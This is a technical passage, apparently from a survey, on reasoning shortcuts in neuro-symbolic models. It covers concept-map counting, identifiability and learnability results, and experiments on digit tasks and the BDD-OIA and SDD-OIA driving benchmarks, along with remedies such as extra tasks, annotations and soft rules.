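Wang and colleagues also tried correcting the extractor's predictions after training, so that the predictions for a batch of test images match the estimated frequencies. This was less dependable. It raised accuracy from 70.3% to 80.7% in one version of the category task but lowered it from 80.2% to 68.9% in another. Small errors in the estimated frequencies could lower accuracy by more than ten points.

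The adjusted pseudo-labels probably made no difference with five digits because the training data had too little information about zeros. The label is 0 only if all five digits are 0, which happens once in 100,000 examples, so a set of 3,000 will almost certainly contain no such example. Without one, an extractor that classifies every 0 as a 1 still gets every training label right, and the labels don't provide enough information to work out how many digits are zeros and how many are ones.

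## Digit sums and XOR: when labels and rules determine the concepts

Researchers count a task's *concept maps* to find out whether its labels leave some concepts undetermined, as they do with the zeros and ones in the five-digit task. A concept map sends each true concept value to the value the extractor predicts for it. The intended map sends every value to itself, and any other map that gives the right label on all the training data is a reasoning shortcut. Most of the theory comes from tasks with digits and bits, where the maps are few enough to count by hand.

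### Sixty ways to read four digits

Suppose the training set for MNIST-Addition has only two examples: a 4 and a 5 with the label 9, and a 3 and a 2 with the label 5. The same network reads every image, so a concept map assigns one digit to all images of a 4, one to all images of a 5, and so on. Ten ordered pairs of digits add up to 9 and six add up to 5, so 10 × 6 = 60 maps give both labels. One of them, an example from Marconato and colleagues, reads 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6. (The extractor never sees the other six digits, so the labels leave their readings completely open.)

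More training pairs reduce the number quickly:

| Training examples | Maps that fit |
|---|---|
| 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5 | 60 |
| The same two, plus 5 + 5 = 10 | 6 |
| The same two, plus 5 + 3 = 8 | 6 |
| All four | 1 |

The pair 5 + 5 forces the extractor to read 5 as 5, and therefore 4 as 4. The readings of 3 and 2 are undetermined until 5 + 3 fixes the 3, and therefore the 2.

Without the double, 5 + 3 links the four readings but doesn't determine them. If the extractor reads 5 as some digit *a*, it must read 4 as 9 − *a*, 3 as 8 − *a* and 2 as *a* − 3, which works for every *a* from 3 to 8. When one reading in a pair rises, the other falls by the same amount, so every sum stays correct. A double prevents this because both of its readings would change in the same direction, which would change the sum. Three digits that are all paired with each other also prevent it. For example, the sums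 3 + 4 = 7, 3 + 5 = 8 and 4 + 5 = 9 have only one solution. The full MNIST-Addition task includes every pair, so only the intended map fits.

This depends on knowing the sums. Marra and colleagues describe a variant in which a third image replaces the label, and the only rule is that the first two digits add up to the third. Reading every image as 0 satisfies the rule, since 0 + 0 = 0. If the training set contains every possible sum, this is the only shortcut. The reading of each digit from 2 to 9 must be that many times the reading of a 1, and no reading can exceed 9, so the extractor can read a 1 only as 0 or 1.

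### XOR and the choice of extractor

In the XOR task, the input shows two bits, and the label is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are equal. Suppose first that the extractor processes both bits together. A concept map can then send each of the four combinations to any of the four, which makes 4⁴ = 256 maps. To keep the labels right, it has to send 00 and 11 each to either 00 or 11, and 01 and 10 each to either 01 or 10. Each combination has two options, so 2⁴ = 16 maps keep the labels right, and 15 of them are shortcuts.

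Suppose the same network reads each bit separately. It can keep the bit, flip it, always answer 0 or always answer 1. The two constant answers make the bits look equal every time, so they fail whenever the bits differ. Keeping and flipping always give the correct XOR, so flipping is the only shortcut. More training data can't remove it, because flipping both bits never changes whether they are equal.

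*Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Teso and Passerini, 2023) gives a general formula for the number of concept maps that fit the labels when the extractor processes the whole input at once and the training set covers every combination of concepts. If n combinations lead to a given label, each can be mapped to any of the n, which gives nⁿ possibilities. The total is the product of these numbers over all the labels. For the car that stops for a red light or a pedestrian, three combinations lead to stopping and one to going, so 3³ × 1¹ = 27 maps fit. One of these is the correct map, and the other 26 are shortcuts.

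For the sum of two digits, the formula gives about 5 × 10⁷⁸ maps, but only one when the same network processes each digit separately. So the common claim that MNIST-Addition has no shortcuts is true only for disentangled extractors.

The same researchers trained a model on the parity of three bits, where the label indicates whether the number of ones is odd. Four combinations lead to each label, so 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 maps from true bits to predicted bits fit the labels. The network received the bits themselves instead of images, but it still learned a shortcut. If the same network had read each bit separately, there would have been no shortcut, because flipping all three bits changes the parity.

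### The counting formula

All these counts are cases of one formula, which Marconato, Vergari and colleagues introduced in 2023 and the 2026 survey restates:

number of shortcuts = Σ 𝟙[β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data] − 1

The sum runs over every concept map α that the extractor can represent. The letter g stands for a combination of true concepts, and β(g) is the label that K assigns to it. The bracket counts as 1 if the map gives the right label on all the training data and as 0 otherwise. Subtracting 1 removes the intended map, so any count above zero means that the task has shortcuts. (The survey gives the threshold as "greater than 1", which is a slip. It fits the 2023 version of the formula, which still includes the intended map.)

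Marconato and colleagues identify four things that determine the number of shortcuts, one of which is the rules. For two binary concepts, the rule y = 2c₁ + c₂ gives each of the four combinations its own label, so it allows no shortcuts, whereas "c₁ or c₂" allows the 26 in the car example.

Another is the coverage of the training data, since each additional combination g adds a condition that a map has to meet. The table of digit sums shows how much difference two examples can make.

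The number of possible maps also depends on the training objective. Some of the 60 maps above give two different digits the same name, for example by mapping both 2 and 5 to 4. If the loss also penalised merging digits, only 36 maps would remain.

The last factor is the family of extractors, which reduced the number of XOR shortcuts from 15 to one. A later section compares remedies based on each factor.

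### When a count of zero guarantees the right concepts

The formula covers only *deterministic* maps, which send each combination of true concepts to a single prediction. A real extractor outputs probabilities, and it might fit the labels perfectly while spreading probability over several combinations of concepts. Bortolotti and colleagues proved in 2025 that this can't happen if the task has no deterministic shortcuts and certain other conditions hold. Every predictor that makes the labels as probable as possible has then learned the intended concepts, which statisticians call *identifiable*.

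As Marconato and colleagues present it, the theorem assumes that the labels follow from the true concepts under K, that each input determines its concepts, and that each combination of concepts determines one label. It also assumes unlimited data and an inference layer that satisfies *extremality*, which means that splitting probability between concept combinations with different labels never gives any label as high a probability as certainty in one combination would. DeepProbLog satisfies this condition. If the extractor is evenly split between 0 + 1 and 0 + 2, DeepProbLog gives the sums 1 and 2 a probability of 0.5 each, whereas certainty in either pair would give its sum a probability of 1.

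The theorem holds for DeepProbLog because a label's probability can reach 1 only if every concept combination with positive probability produces that label. If an optimal extractor split its probability between two combinations, we could replace the split with either one and still get every label right. That would give a second deterministic map that fits the labels, which a count of zero rules out.

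The survey states that extremality also holds for Logic Tensor Networks with standard families of fuzzy operators, but the Łukasiewicz "or" seems to be an exception. In the earlier example with three hazards, a degree of 0.34 for each gave "stop" a perfect score. An extractor can produce these degrees by giving "all three hazards" a probability of 34% and "no hazards" 66%. This mixture mostly favours "go", yet it scores as well for "stop" as certainty would.

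The guarantee can also fail when K leaves the label open for some combinations of concepts. Marconato and colleagues showed that some optimal extractors may then not be mixtures of deterministic maps, and that such extractors may even be the only optimal ones. Counting deterministic maps would miss them.

Deterministic shortcuts, by contrast, are the same for every design in the previous sections. Inference layers differ in how they combine uncertain concepts, so when the extractor is certain of one combination, they must all return the label that K assigns to it. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) similarly points out that softening a rule with fuzzy logic for training usually preserves the best solutions of the original problem, including the unintended ones. Replacing one inference layer with another therefore can't remove a deterministic shortcut.

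The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training reaches an optimum, as the runs that swapped cats and birds in Gao and Jiang's experiment show.

### How large the concept error can be when the label error is small

Trained models rarely get every label right, so several researchers have asked how many concepts can be wrong when only a few labels are. Yang and colleagues (2024), whose results the survey summarises, start from a measure called *knowledge complexity*. It is the average number of concept combinations that a label excludes:

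KC = Σ p(y) × (number of combinations that are inconsistent with y)

Here p(y) is how often the label y occurs. With N combinations, KC is at most N − 1. In the XOR task, each label excludes two of the four combinations, so KC is 2 out of a maximum of 3. For the sum of two digits, with all digits equally common, KC is 93.3 out of a maximum of 99.

Yang and colleagues proved that whenever KC is below its maximum, some extractor gets every label right but has an infinite concept risk. The concept risk is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the extractor gives to the true concepts. It is infinite if that probability is zero for even a small share of the images, so an extractor can have infinite risk and still identify the concepts correctly in most images.

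KC reaches its maximum only if every label that occurs has exactly one possible explanation. This condition is very strict, since labels that meet it already contain as much information as concept annotations. The proof allows the extractor to be any function, so its conclusion is the same for XOR and addition, even though an extractor that reads each digit separately can learn the digits from their sums.

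#### Reading each object with the same network

Wang, Tsamoura and Roth (2023), in *On Learning Latent Models with Multi-Instance Weak Supervision*, study that kind of extractor. One network reads k images, and the rule computes a label from the k readings. They prove that such a task is learnable under every data distribution exactly when the rule meets a condition now called *k-unambiguity*, which requires that repeating one concept k times never gives the same label as repeating a different concept k times. Sums of two digits meet the condition because 0 + 0, 1 + 1, 2 + 2 and so on are all different. XOR doesn't, because 0 XOR 0 and 1 XOR 1 are both 0.

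The condition is necessary because "whatever the distribution" includes a training set in which every image shows the same digit. If the network misreads that digit and the label stays the same, nothing in the data can correct the mistake.

When the condition holds, the concept error is at most of the order of

(label error)^(1/k).

To derive the bound for two digits, let q be the probability that a random image shows digit i and the network reads it as a different digit j. If the two images in an example are independent, the network makes this misreading on both with probability q². The predicted label is then the one for j and j instead of i and i, which is wrong by k-unambiguity. The label error is therefore at least the sum of q² over all 90 possible misreadings. For a given concept error e, this sum is smallest when all 90 are equally common, which makes it e²/90. So e is at most √(90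 × label error).

This guarantee is weak because up to 95% of the digits could be wrong if 1% of the labels are wrong, as in the older bound for finding the larger digit.

Sums allow a much tighter bound because changing a single digit always changes the sum. If exactly one of the two readings is wrong, the label must be wrong, so the label error is at least 2e(1 − e). With a label error of 1%, e must be below about 0.5% or above about 99.5%. The weaker bound excludes the high values, so at most about 0.5% of the digits are wrong. Wang and colleagues prove the general result that, under the stricter condition, the concept error is of the order of the label error.

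The two conditions also require different amounts of training data. With c possible concept values and a tolerated concept error of ε, the number of examples needed under k-unambiguity alone grows roughly as c^(2k−2)/ε^k. Halving ε then takes about four times as many examples for products of two digits and about sixteen times as many for products of four digits. Under the stricter condition, the number grows roughly as 1/ε. Both formulas contain an unspecified constant, so an engineer can't use them to calculate how many examples to collect.

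These results assume that the images in each example are independent, so that doubles such as 5 + 5 eventually appear. The training set with 60 maps had no doubles, which is why it could allow so many maps even though addition is k-unambiguous.

Products fail the stricter condition because 0 × 1 and 0 × 2 are equal, so when one digit is 0, a mistake in the other doesn't change the label. Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, found this kind of error in trained models. Across ten training runs per arithmetic task, Xu checked 40,000 predictions and found 94 in which wrong digits led to the right label, which was a product equal to zero in every case.

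When Xu changed the rule so that 7 took over the role of 0, all the errors moved to the new value. The models produced 9.4 such cases per run, compared with the 6.2 expected from independent misreadings at the models' own error rates. Training therefore seems to add to the problem, perhaps because a product of zero gives the network no information about the other digit. The errors were still rare, and were isolated misreadings rather than a consistent renaming of digits.

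#### Treating the task as a puzzle

He and Li (2025), in *A Learnability Analysis on Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, make a stronger assumption about the extractor. They assume it already groups the images correctly, so that all images of a 4 are in one group that contains no other digit. The remaining task is to name each group so that the rules give the correct label for every training example, which is a *constraint satisfaction problem*. He and Li prove that the concepts are learnable if this problem has exactly one solution and unlearnable if it has several.

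With one solution, the number of training examples needed is

N > (1/κ) × ln(B/ε),

where B is the number of possible concept sequences and κ is the probability of the rarest one. For sums of two digits, with all digits equally common, B is 100 and κ is 0.01. An ε of 1% then requires about 920 examples. That is enough to make it very likely that every pair of digits has appeared, but it leaves out the data that the network needs to learn to group the images.

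When a task has several solutions, He and Li count the concepts on which the solutions disagree. If there are d such concepts out of L, the average error of the solutions is at most d/L, assuming all concepts are equally common. When the label is the remainder of the digit sum after division by 9, the digits 0 and 9 are interchangeable, so the bound is 2/10. For XOR the bound is 1, because the flip changes both bits.

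He and Li's experiments with handwritten digits and Japanese characters agreed with the theory. Models that predicted the labels correctly also learned accurate concepts when the task had one solution, but on tasks with many disputed concepts, concept accuracy stayed low even as the training set grew. They also combined several unlearnable tasks into a learnable one, a remedy discussed later.

The puzzle and k-unambiguity can give different answers for the same rule. Suppose the label indicates whether the first of two digits is smaller than, equal to or larger than the second. Every double has the label "equal", so the rule isn't k-unambiguous, and a training set showing only one digit would teach the network nothing. But if every pair occurs, the network's map must preserve the order of all ten digits to fit the labels, and only the intended map does. The answers differ because Wang and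 colleagues' condition covers the worst possible dataset, while He and Li assume that every sequence of concepts occurs.

### Checking a task before training

The count depends only on the rules, the coverage of the data, the objective and the family of extractors, so engineers can estimate it before training. Doing this by hand soon becomes impossible as concepts are added, because an extractor that processes k binary concepts together has (2ᵏ)^(2ᵏ) possible maps, which is 256 for two concepts, about 17 million for three and about 2 × 10¹⁹ for four.

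The program countrss, part of the rsbench collection of test tasks, automates the count. Marconato and colleagues explain that it represents a concept map as a table of zeros and ones, with true concept values in the rows and predicted values in the columns. It then builds a logical formula that a table satisfies only if the map gives the right labels, and counts the tables that satisfy it. For most tasks it uses an approximate counter, whose answer is within a chosen margin of the exact count with a chosen probability. The encoding assumes a disentangled extractor, because without this assumption the formula would be far too large for current solvers. A count of zero is therefore no guarantee for a network that processes the whole input at once.

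Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026), ask whether any shortcut exists. Like He and Li, they treat the task as a constraint satisfaction problem, and they mainly consider one-to-one maps, which give every concept a different name. In one example, the digits are 0 to 3 and the known sums are 0 + 3 = 3 and 1 + 2 = 3. Eight one-to-one maps fit these sums. Annotating the 1 leaves two of them, because the 0 and the 3 can still be swapped. The paper counts 4 maps at this step, including some that aren't one-to-one. A second annotation, for the 0, leaves only the intended map.

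One test for shortcuts is to swap two concepts and check whether all the labels stay right. A task passes if every swap makes some label wrong. Takemura and colleagues prove that a task without shortcuts always passes, but a task that passes can still have shortcuts. Suppose three digits have the values 0, 1 and 2, and the only rules are that the second is one more than the first and the third is one more than the second, where 0 follows 2. Any swap breaks a rule, but adding one or two to every digit gives the readings 1, 2, 0 and 2, 0, 1, which satisfy the rules as well as 0, 1, 2 does.

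No efficient test for shortcuts is likely to work for every task, because Takemura and colleagues proved that deciding whether a task is free of them is coNP-complete. A single alternative map is easy to verify and proves that a shortcut exists, but no known method can efficiently prove in every case that there is no such map. Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, as hard as the weighted model counting in DeepProbLog. Finding the smallest set of candidate annotations that removes them is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known for that either.

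They also tried to explain shortcuts by symmetry, looking for renamings of the concepts that turn every map that fits into another that fits. Xu points out that their definition uses one shared renaming for all concepts, which makes sense for digits but not for a scene whose objects have colours, shapes and sizes. The definition can be applied to such scenes by adding dummy values until every property has equally many options, but the results are misleading. On CLE4EVR, a task with pictures of simple objects, 90.91% of the pairs of solutions then appeared to have no symmetry connecting them, compared with 0% when each property had its own renaming.

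Takemura and colleagues ran their checker on eight tasks, with and without the restriction to one-to-one maps. It stopped after finding 10,000 maps:

| Task | Shortcuts, any map | Shortcuts, one-to-one |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half | 2 | 0 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 35 | 1 |
| MNIST-Math | 4 | 0 |
| CLE4EVR (objects) | at least 10,000 | 5,759 |
| Kandinsky (shapes) | at least 10,000 | 3,455 |
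| BDD-OIA (driving) | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 |
| SDD-OIA (driving) | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 |

Each check took about half a second or less. The zeros in the last column depend on the assumption that the extractor never gives two digits the same name. MNIST-Half uses the digits 0 to 4 and the sums 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. The extractor can get all four sums right by reading 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3, or by reading 2 as 4, 3 as 1 and 4 as 2. Both maps merge digits, so the one-to-one count excludes them, but the standard training loss does not prevent a network from learning them.

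The figures for the last four tasks come from only two to eight artificial examples each, and the Kandinsky check also used a reduced set of concepts. Adding examples can only remove maps, so a count of zero on a few examples would also have held for the full training set. A high count may fall as examples are added, so the checker's result for BDD-OIA doesn't show how many shortcuts remain across the thousands of real driving scenes in that dataset.

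## Driving scenes: correct actions from wrong concepts

Engineers can count concept maps to find which errors a task permits, but not to predict which ones a trained network will make. The main realistic test is BDD-OIA, the dashcam task from the first section. Researchers can train a network on its actions alone, then use its annotations to check the concepts the network learned.

### The scenes and the rules

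Xu and colleagues selected clips from different times of day and kinds of weather. They used only the last frame of each clip, which gave 16,082 images for training, 2,270 for validation and 4,572 for testing. The average image contains 8 pedestrians and 11.8 vehicles. Few clips offered a chance to turn, so the researchers counted lane changes as turns.

The 21 concepts are reasons for or against the four actions:

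| Action | Reasons for | Reasons against |
|---|---|---|
| Move forward | green light, moving traffic to follow, clear road | any reason to stop |
| Stop or slow down | red light, stop sign, or an obstacle (car, person, rider, other) | none listed |
| Turn left | left-turn lane, light allows it, car in front is turning left | no lane, an obstacle or a solid line on the left |
| Turn right | the same three for the right | the same three for the right |

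The dataset came without formal rules. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, list the ones that neuro-symbolic researchers added for moving and stopping:

- (green light ∨ moving traffic ∨ clear road) ⇒ forward
- (red light ∨ stop sign ∨ obstacle) ⇒ stop
- stop ⇒ ¬forward

Here ⇒ means "implies" and ¬ means "not". The first section gives the rules for turning. Further formulas keep the concepts consistent, such as one stating that the road is clear exactly when there is no obstacle.

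Confusing a red light with a person doesn't change the action these rules predict, and the data provide little other signal for telling the two apart. In Xu and colleagues' annotations, a red light is a reason to stop in 5,381 clips and a person in only 163.

Many other confusions also leave the predicted action correct. Marconato and colleagues counted 280 combinations of concepts that lead to stopping and 7 that lead to moving forward. Under the same assumptions as in the previous section, the product formula gives about 10⁹⁰³ concept maps that fit the labels for all four actions together.

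### Training on actions alone

Most studies of this task report the F1 score for each action and each concept:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of images in which the extractor correctly detects the concept, FP the number of false detections and FN the number of misses. Plain accuracy is misleading for rare concepts. An extractor that never detected a person would be right about that concept in 99.3% of the clips, but its F1 would be zero. Researchers then average the F1 scores over all concepts, so a rare concept counts as much as a common one.

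In 2023, Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog on the actions alone. They chose it because it was the only design they studied that guarantees that the actions follow the rules. Its extractor received features from a pretrained object detector and predicted all 21 concepts together. The table compares it with two models that learned from concept annotations. One of these, CBM-AUC, is a neural model without logical rules that predicts the actions from its concepts and additional learned features.

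| Model | Training signal | Action F1 | Concept F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | actions | 0.714 | 0.394 |
| DeepProbLog's rules on a fixed extractor | concepts | 0.648 | 0.603 |
| CBM-AUC | actions and concepts | 0.708 | 0.621 |

DeepProbLog predicted the actions as well as CBM-AUC did, and its actions always satisfied K. Neither result suffered from its poor concepts.

The extractor with better concepts produced worse actions, so training on the actions can reward wrong concepts. This is probably because the rules turn a misread concept into a wrong action, and an extractor trained on the actions can avoid this by changing what its outputs stand for. For instance, it can use "red light" for anything that makes traffic stop. By contrast, in Xu and colleagues' own network, where the actions don't depend on the predicted explanations, training on the annotations as well raised action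 F1 from 0.675 to 0.734.

Over ten runs, DeepProbLog's action F1 varied by only 0.001, but its concept F1 varied by 0.062. Models with nearly the same action F1 had therefore learned noticeably different concepts.

Marconato and colleagues also published *confusion matrices*, tables with a row for each true combination of concepts and a column for each predicted one. A perfect extractor fills only the diagonal. For some actions, DeepProbLog predicted the same combination for every training scene, so it filled a single column.

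### The same pattern in 2026

*Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (Song and Hoehndorf, 2026) uses a simpler version of BDD-OIA. It merges the 21 annotations into six concepts (red light, green light, pedestrian, rider, vehicle ahead and clear path) and keeps one label, stop or go. The car may go if there is a green light or a clear path, and none of the other four concepts is present. This rule agreed with 97.1% of the annotated labels, but it leaves the concepts very uncertain because 61 of the 64 possible concept combinations mean "stop".

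| Model | Label accuracy | Concept F1 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 76.6% | 0.309 |
| Semantic probabilistic layer | 76.6% | 0.279 |
| Extractor trained with all concept annotations | 77.0% | 0.456 |

An engineer who saw only the label accuracies could not tell that the last model had much better concepts. Song and Hoehndorf also tested several methods for reducing shortcuts, and none raised concept F1 above 0.37.

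However, the extractor reached only 0.456 even with all the annotations. Much of the concept error therefore arises because these concepts are hard to recognise in the image features, and only the gap between 0.456 and the other scores can be attributed to missing concept supervision. The corresponding gap in the 2023 experiment was about 0.21, but the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable because the concepts differ.

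### rsbench and its synthetic driving scenes

BDD-OIA is a fixed collection of photographs, so researchers can't use it to create unfamiliar situations. Bortolotti and colleagues built SDD-OIA for this purpose, as part of *rsbench*, a set of benchmark tasks that permit reasoning shortcuts. SDD-OIA keeps the actions, concepts and rules of BDD-OIA but uses computer-generated traffic scenes. Its generator picks the actions, then picks concepts that lead to them, then renders a matching 3D scene. The standard version has 6,820 training images.

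The rest of rsbench consists of arithmetic with handwritten digits, logical formulas over handwritten zeros and ones, and puzzles about coloured shapes. Every task except BDD-OIA has a generator that lets users control which combinations of concepts appear in training and testing.

Bortolotti and colleagues trained DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks (LTN) on three of the tasks, using labels alone and ten runs for each:

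| Task | Inference layer | Label F1 | Concept F1 | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDD-OIA (driving) | DeepProbLog | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| SDD-OIA (driving) | LTN | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.81 |
| Kand-Logic (coloured shapes) | DeepProbLog | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Kand-Logic (coloured shapes) | LTN | 0.77 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd (digit sums) | DeepProbLog | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd (digit sums) | LTN | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.70 |

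On the driving scenes, the two layers did about equally well on actions and equally poorly on concepts, which fits the theoretical result that they have the same deterministic shortcuts.

The last column is a score that Bortolotti and colleagues introduced to measure how far an extractor merges different concepts:

collapse = 1 − p/m

Here p is the number of distinct concept combinations that the extractor predicts on the test set, and m is the number that occur there as either true or predicted combinations. On SDD-OIA, DeepProbLog scored 0.86, so it predicted only about 14% of the m combinations.

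### What the collapse score misses

The car with two concepts shows why a low collapse score can be misleading. Suppose a test set contains all four combinations of red light and pedestrian equally often. One extractor reports a red light for every pedestrian and never reports a pedestrian. Another swaps the two concepts:

| True scene | Merging extractor | Swapping extractor |
|---|---|---|
| neither | neither | neither |
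| red light | red light | pedestrian |
| pedestrian | red light | red light |
| both | red light | both |
| **Collapse** | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Concept accuracy** | 62.5% | 50% |

Both extractors always lead to the right action. The swapping extractor gets more concepts wrong, but its collapse score is perfect because it predicts all four combinations.

Trained models make this kind of error too. Bortolotti and colleagues trained DeepProbLog to predict the parity of four handwritten bits, with a separate network for each bit. It reached 99% label accuracy with a collapse of 0.01, but identified only 51% of the bits correctly. Flipping an even number of bits never changes the parity. There are eight ways to do this, including flipping none, and six of them flip exactly two bits, which gives a concept accuracy of 50%.

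Collapse therefore helps engineers recognise one type of shortcut, but only a comparison with the true concepts can rule out the others. Accuracy, F1 and confusion matrices all need concept annotations, so engineers who trained without any still have to annotate a test set.

### The ambulance

The ambulance example from the first section shows how a shortcut becomes dangerous when the rules change. The ambulance follows the same rule as the car except in an emergency, when it has to stop only for pedestrians.

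Suppose a pedestrian is crossing the road and there is no red light. The table gives the probability of stopping for a correct extractor and for one that has learned to report pedestrians as red lights:

| Extractor | Red light | Pedestrian | Car stops | Ambulance stops in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Shortcut | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

In the car, both extractors lead to a stopping probability of 1 − 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.95. In the ambulance, where red lights no longer matter, the shortcut extractor leads to a stopping probability of only 0.05. The inference layer applies the new rule correctly, but its input from the extractor wrongly indicates a red light and no pedestrian.

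Bortolotti and colleagues tried this on SDD-OIA by changing the rules for stopping and turning. DeepProbLog's action F1 fell from 0.80 to 0.62, and LTN's fell from 0.82 to 0.72. These scores are averages over all four actions, so they don't measure how often the ambulance would have driven at a pedestrian. The experiment also didn't include an extractor with full concept annotations, which would have helped estimate how much of the drop came from ordinary recognition errors.

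The score of a purely neural classifier built on CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions, fell only from 0.90 to 0.81. It isn't clear how to interpret this, because the classifier has no rules for engineers to replace.

### Later tasks, proofs and explanations

Shortcuts cause similar trouble in *continual learning*, where a model learns tasks one after another and has to retain the earlier ones. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) studied this setting, introduced the term "reasoning shortcut" for these predictors, and proposed the digit task MNIST-EvenOdd. In a later version by Marconato and colleagues, the even digits appear only in the sums 0 + 6, 2 + 8, 4 + 6 and 4 + 8, and the odd digits only in 1 + 5, 3 + 7, 1 + 9 and 3 + 9.

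An extractor can get all eight sums right using only three digits:

| True digits | Reading |
|---|---|
| 0, 1, 5 and 6 | 3 |
| 2, 3, 7 and 8 | 5 |
| 4 and 9 | 7 |

Suppose a model learns to add pairs of even digits, then pairs of odd digits, and is then given a third task that pairs an even digit with an odd one. It reads every digit as an odd number, so every sum it predicts is even. The correct sums in the third task are all odd, so the model gets every one wrong. A training method that prevents forgetting would make this worse, because it would preserve the wrong readings.

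Marconato and colleagues found this kind of shortcut when they trained on the even and odd sums together, with the same network reading both digits:

| Inference layer | Label F1 | Concept F1 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.851 | 0.001 |
| Semantic loss | 0.993 | 0.002 |
| LTN | 0.981 | 0.003 |

In the confusion matrices they published, DeepProbLog and LTN each used only three digits.

Marconato and colleagues argue in their survey that this problem can also undermine formal verification. Engineers might want to prove that a vehicle always stops for pedestrians, but the proof can refer only to the extractor's output for "pedestrian". For the ambulance, a verifier could correctly prove that a high value of this output always leads to stopping, but the proof would not protect a pedestrian whom the extractor reports as a red light. This limitation follows from what the proof covers, so it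 doesn't depend on any experiment.

The BDD-OIA results are direct evidence about explanations. A predictor that assigns the same concepts to every scene with a given action will produce the same explanation for that action every time. An engineer who reads only the predictor's logs would still find a plausible reason for each action.

### Are the benchmarks to blame?

A sceptic could fairly object that much of this evidence comes from tasks researchers designed to make models fail. Bortolotti and colleagues chose tasks for rsbench that permit shortcuts, and MNIST-EvenOdd leaves out 84 of the 100 possible pairs of digits.

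The objection is weaker for BDD-OIA, which Xu and colleagues built in 2020 to study explanations, three years before the first papers on reasoning shortcuts. Its photographs are real, and its labels are people's judgements about what a driver could do. More realistic rules didn't remove the ambiguity, since they allow far more shortcuts than the two-concept rule for the car.

The training signal is less realistic than the images. Developers of self-driving cars often train object detectors on annotated images, and the video archive from which Xu and colleagues took their clips already includes the positions of many objects. Models therefore don't need to learn what a pedestrian looks like from "stop" and "go" labels. The experiments are more relevant to fields where annotations of the concepts don't exist or cost too much.

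The annotations also contain errors. Marconato and colleagues found many images in which a left turn was possible but the annotators had marked the concepts that would permit it as absent. A correct extractor would lose points on these images, so the concept scores probably overstate the error. Annotation errors are unlikely to explain the whole gap between 0.394 and 0.603, since both extractors were scored against the same test annotations. However, the extractor trained on annotations could have learned to reproduce some of their errors.

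## Which additions make the extractor learn the intended concepts

Labels and rules alone produced poor concepts on the driving scenes, so engineers who need reliable concepts have to add tasks, more rules, loss penalties or concept annotations, or restrict what the extractor can learn. Some of these remedies provably reduce the number of concept maps that fit the training data, while others have only experimental support.

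### The sixty maps again

The sums 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5 allow 60 ways to read the digits 2 to 5. The table shows how many remain after each addition:

| Addition | Maps left |
|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| No two digits may share a reading | 36 |
| Label for whether the first digit is larger | 15 |
| Label for the product | 4 |
| Labels for the product and the larger digit | 1 |
| Annotations for the 4 | 6 |
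| Annotations for the 4 and the 5 | 6 |
| Annotations for the 4 and the 3 | 1 |

Only 4 and 5 add to 9 and multiply to 20, and only 2 and 3 add to 5 and multiply to 6. But swapping the two digits in a pair changes neither the sum nor the product, so each pair can be read in two ways, which gives four possible maps. Asking which digit is larger rules out the swaps.

Annotating the 4 also determines the 5, because their sum is known, but it gives no information about the 3 or the 2. Annotating the 5 as well is therefore redundant.

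In 2023, Marconato and colleagues derived formulas that count the maps a perfectly trained extractor could have learned when annotations, extra tasks or reconstruction are added. The formulas don't guarantee that training will reach one of these maps. The researchers tested entropy-based penalties only in experiments and derived no formula for them.

### Extra tasks and extra rules

If an extractor is used for several tasks, its concept map must give the right labels in all of them. Training on several tasks is equivalent to training on one task whose K joins all their rules with "and". Engineers need to find a second task that depends on the same concepts and get labels for it.

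Marconato and colleagues tested this on three pairs of digits, with the sum, the product or both as labels. The table shows the F1 scores for the digits:

| Labels | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Product | 0.376 | 0.761 | 0.781 |
| Both | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.983 |

Sums and products can be enough to identify digits, despite the swaps, when digits recur with different partners. If the training set pairs a 4 with a 5 and also with a 7, the extractor must read the 4 as 4 or 5 to fit the first pair and as 4 or 7 to fit the second, so only 4 is possible. Similarly, He and Li made concepts learnable by combining tasks that were unlearnable on their own.

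An expert can also add rules about the concepts themselves, but a strict rule that is wrong may exclude the intended concepts. Song and Hoehndorf therefore use soft rules, which make a combination of concepts less likely without forbidding it. Each violated rule multiplies the combination's weight by e^(−βλ), where λ is the weight of that rule and β the strength of all the soft rules together. The loss is

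−ln(Z_y / Z_all),

where Z_all adds up the weights of all combinations and Z_y adds up only those that give the observed label.

Suppose a car must stop if and only if the light is red, and the extractor gives "red" and "green" a probability of 0.6 each. The label "stop" alone gives no information about "green". A soft rule that the two lamps are never on together, with β = λ = 1, multiplies the weight of "both on" by 0.37, so the probability of "stop" becomes 0.372 / 0.772 = 0.48. This probability would rise if "green" became less likely, so training on "stop" now also lowers the probability of "green".

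The effect disappears once the extractor's probabilities reach 0 or 1. For example, if it gives both lamps a probability of 1, Z_y and Z_all are both 0.37, so the label has probability 1 and the violation adds nothing to the loss. A soft rule can therefore guide training towards better concepts, but the shortcuts are still among the best solutions.

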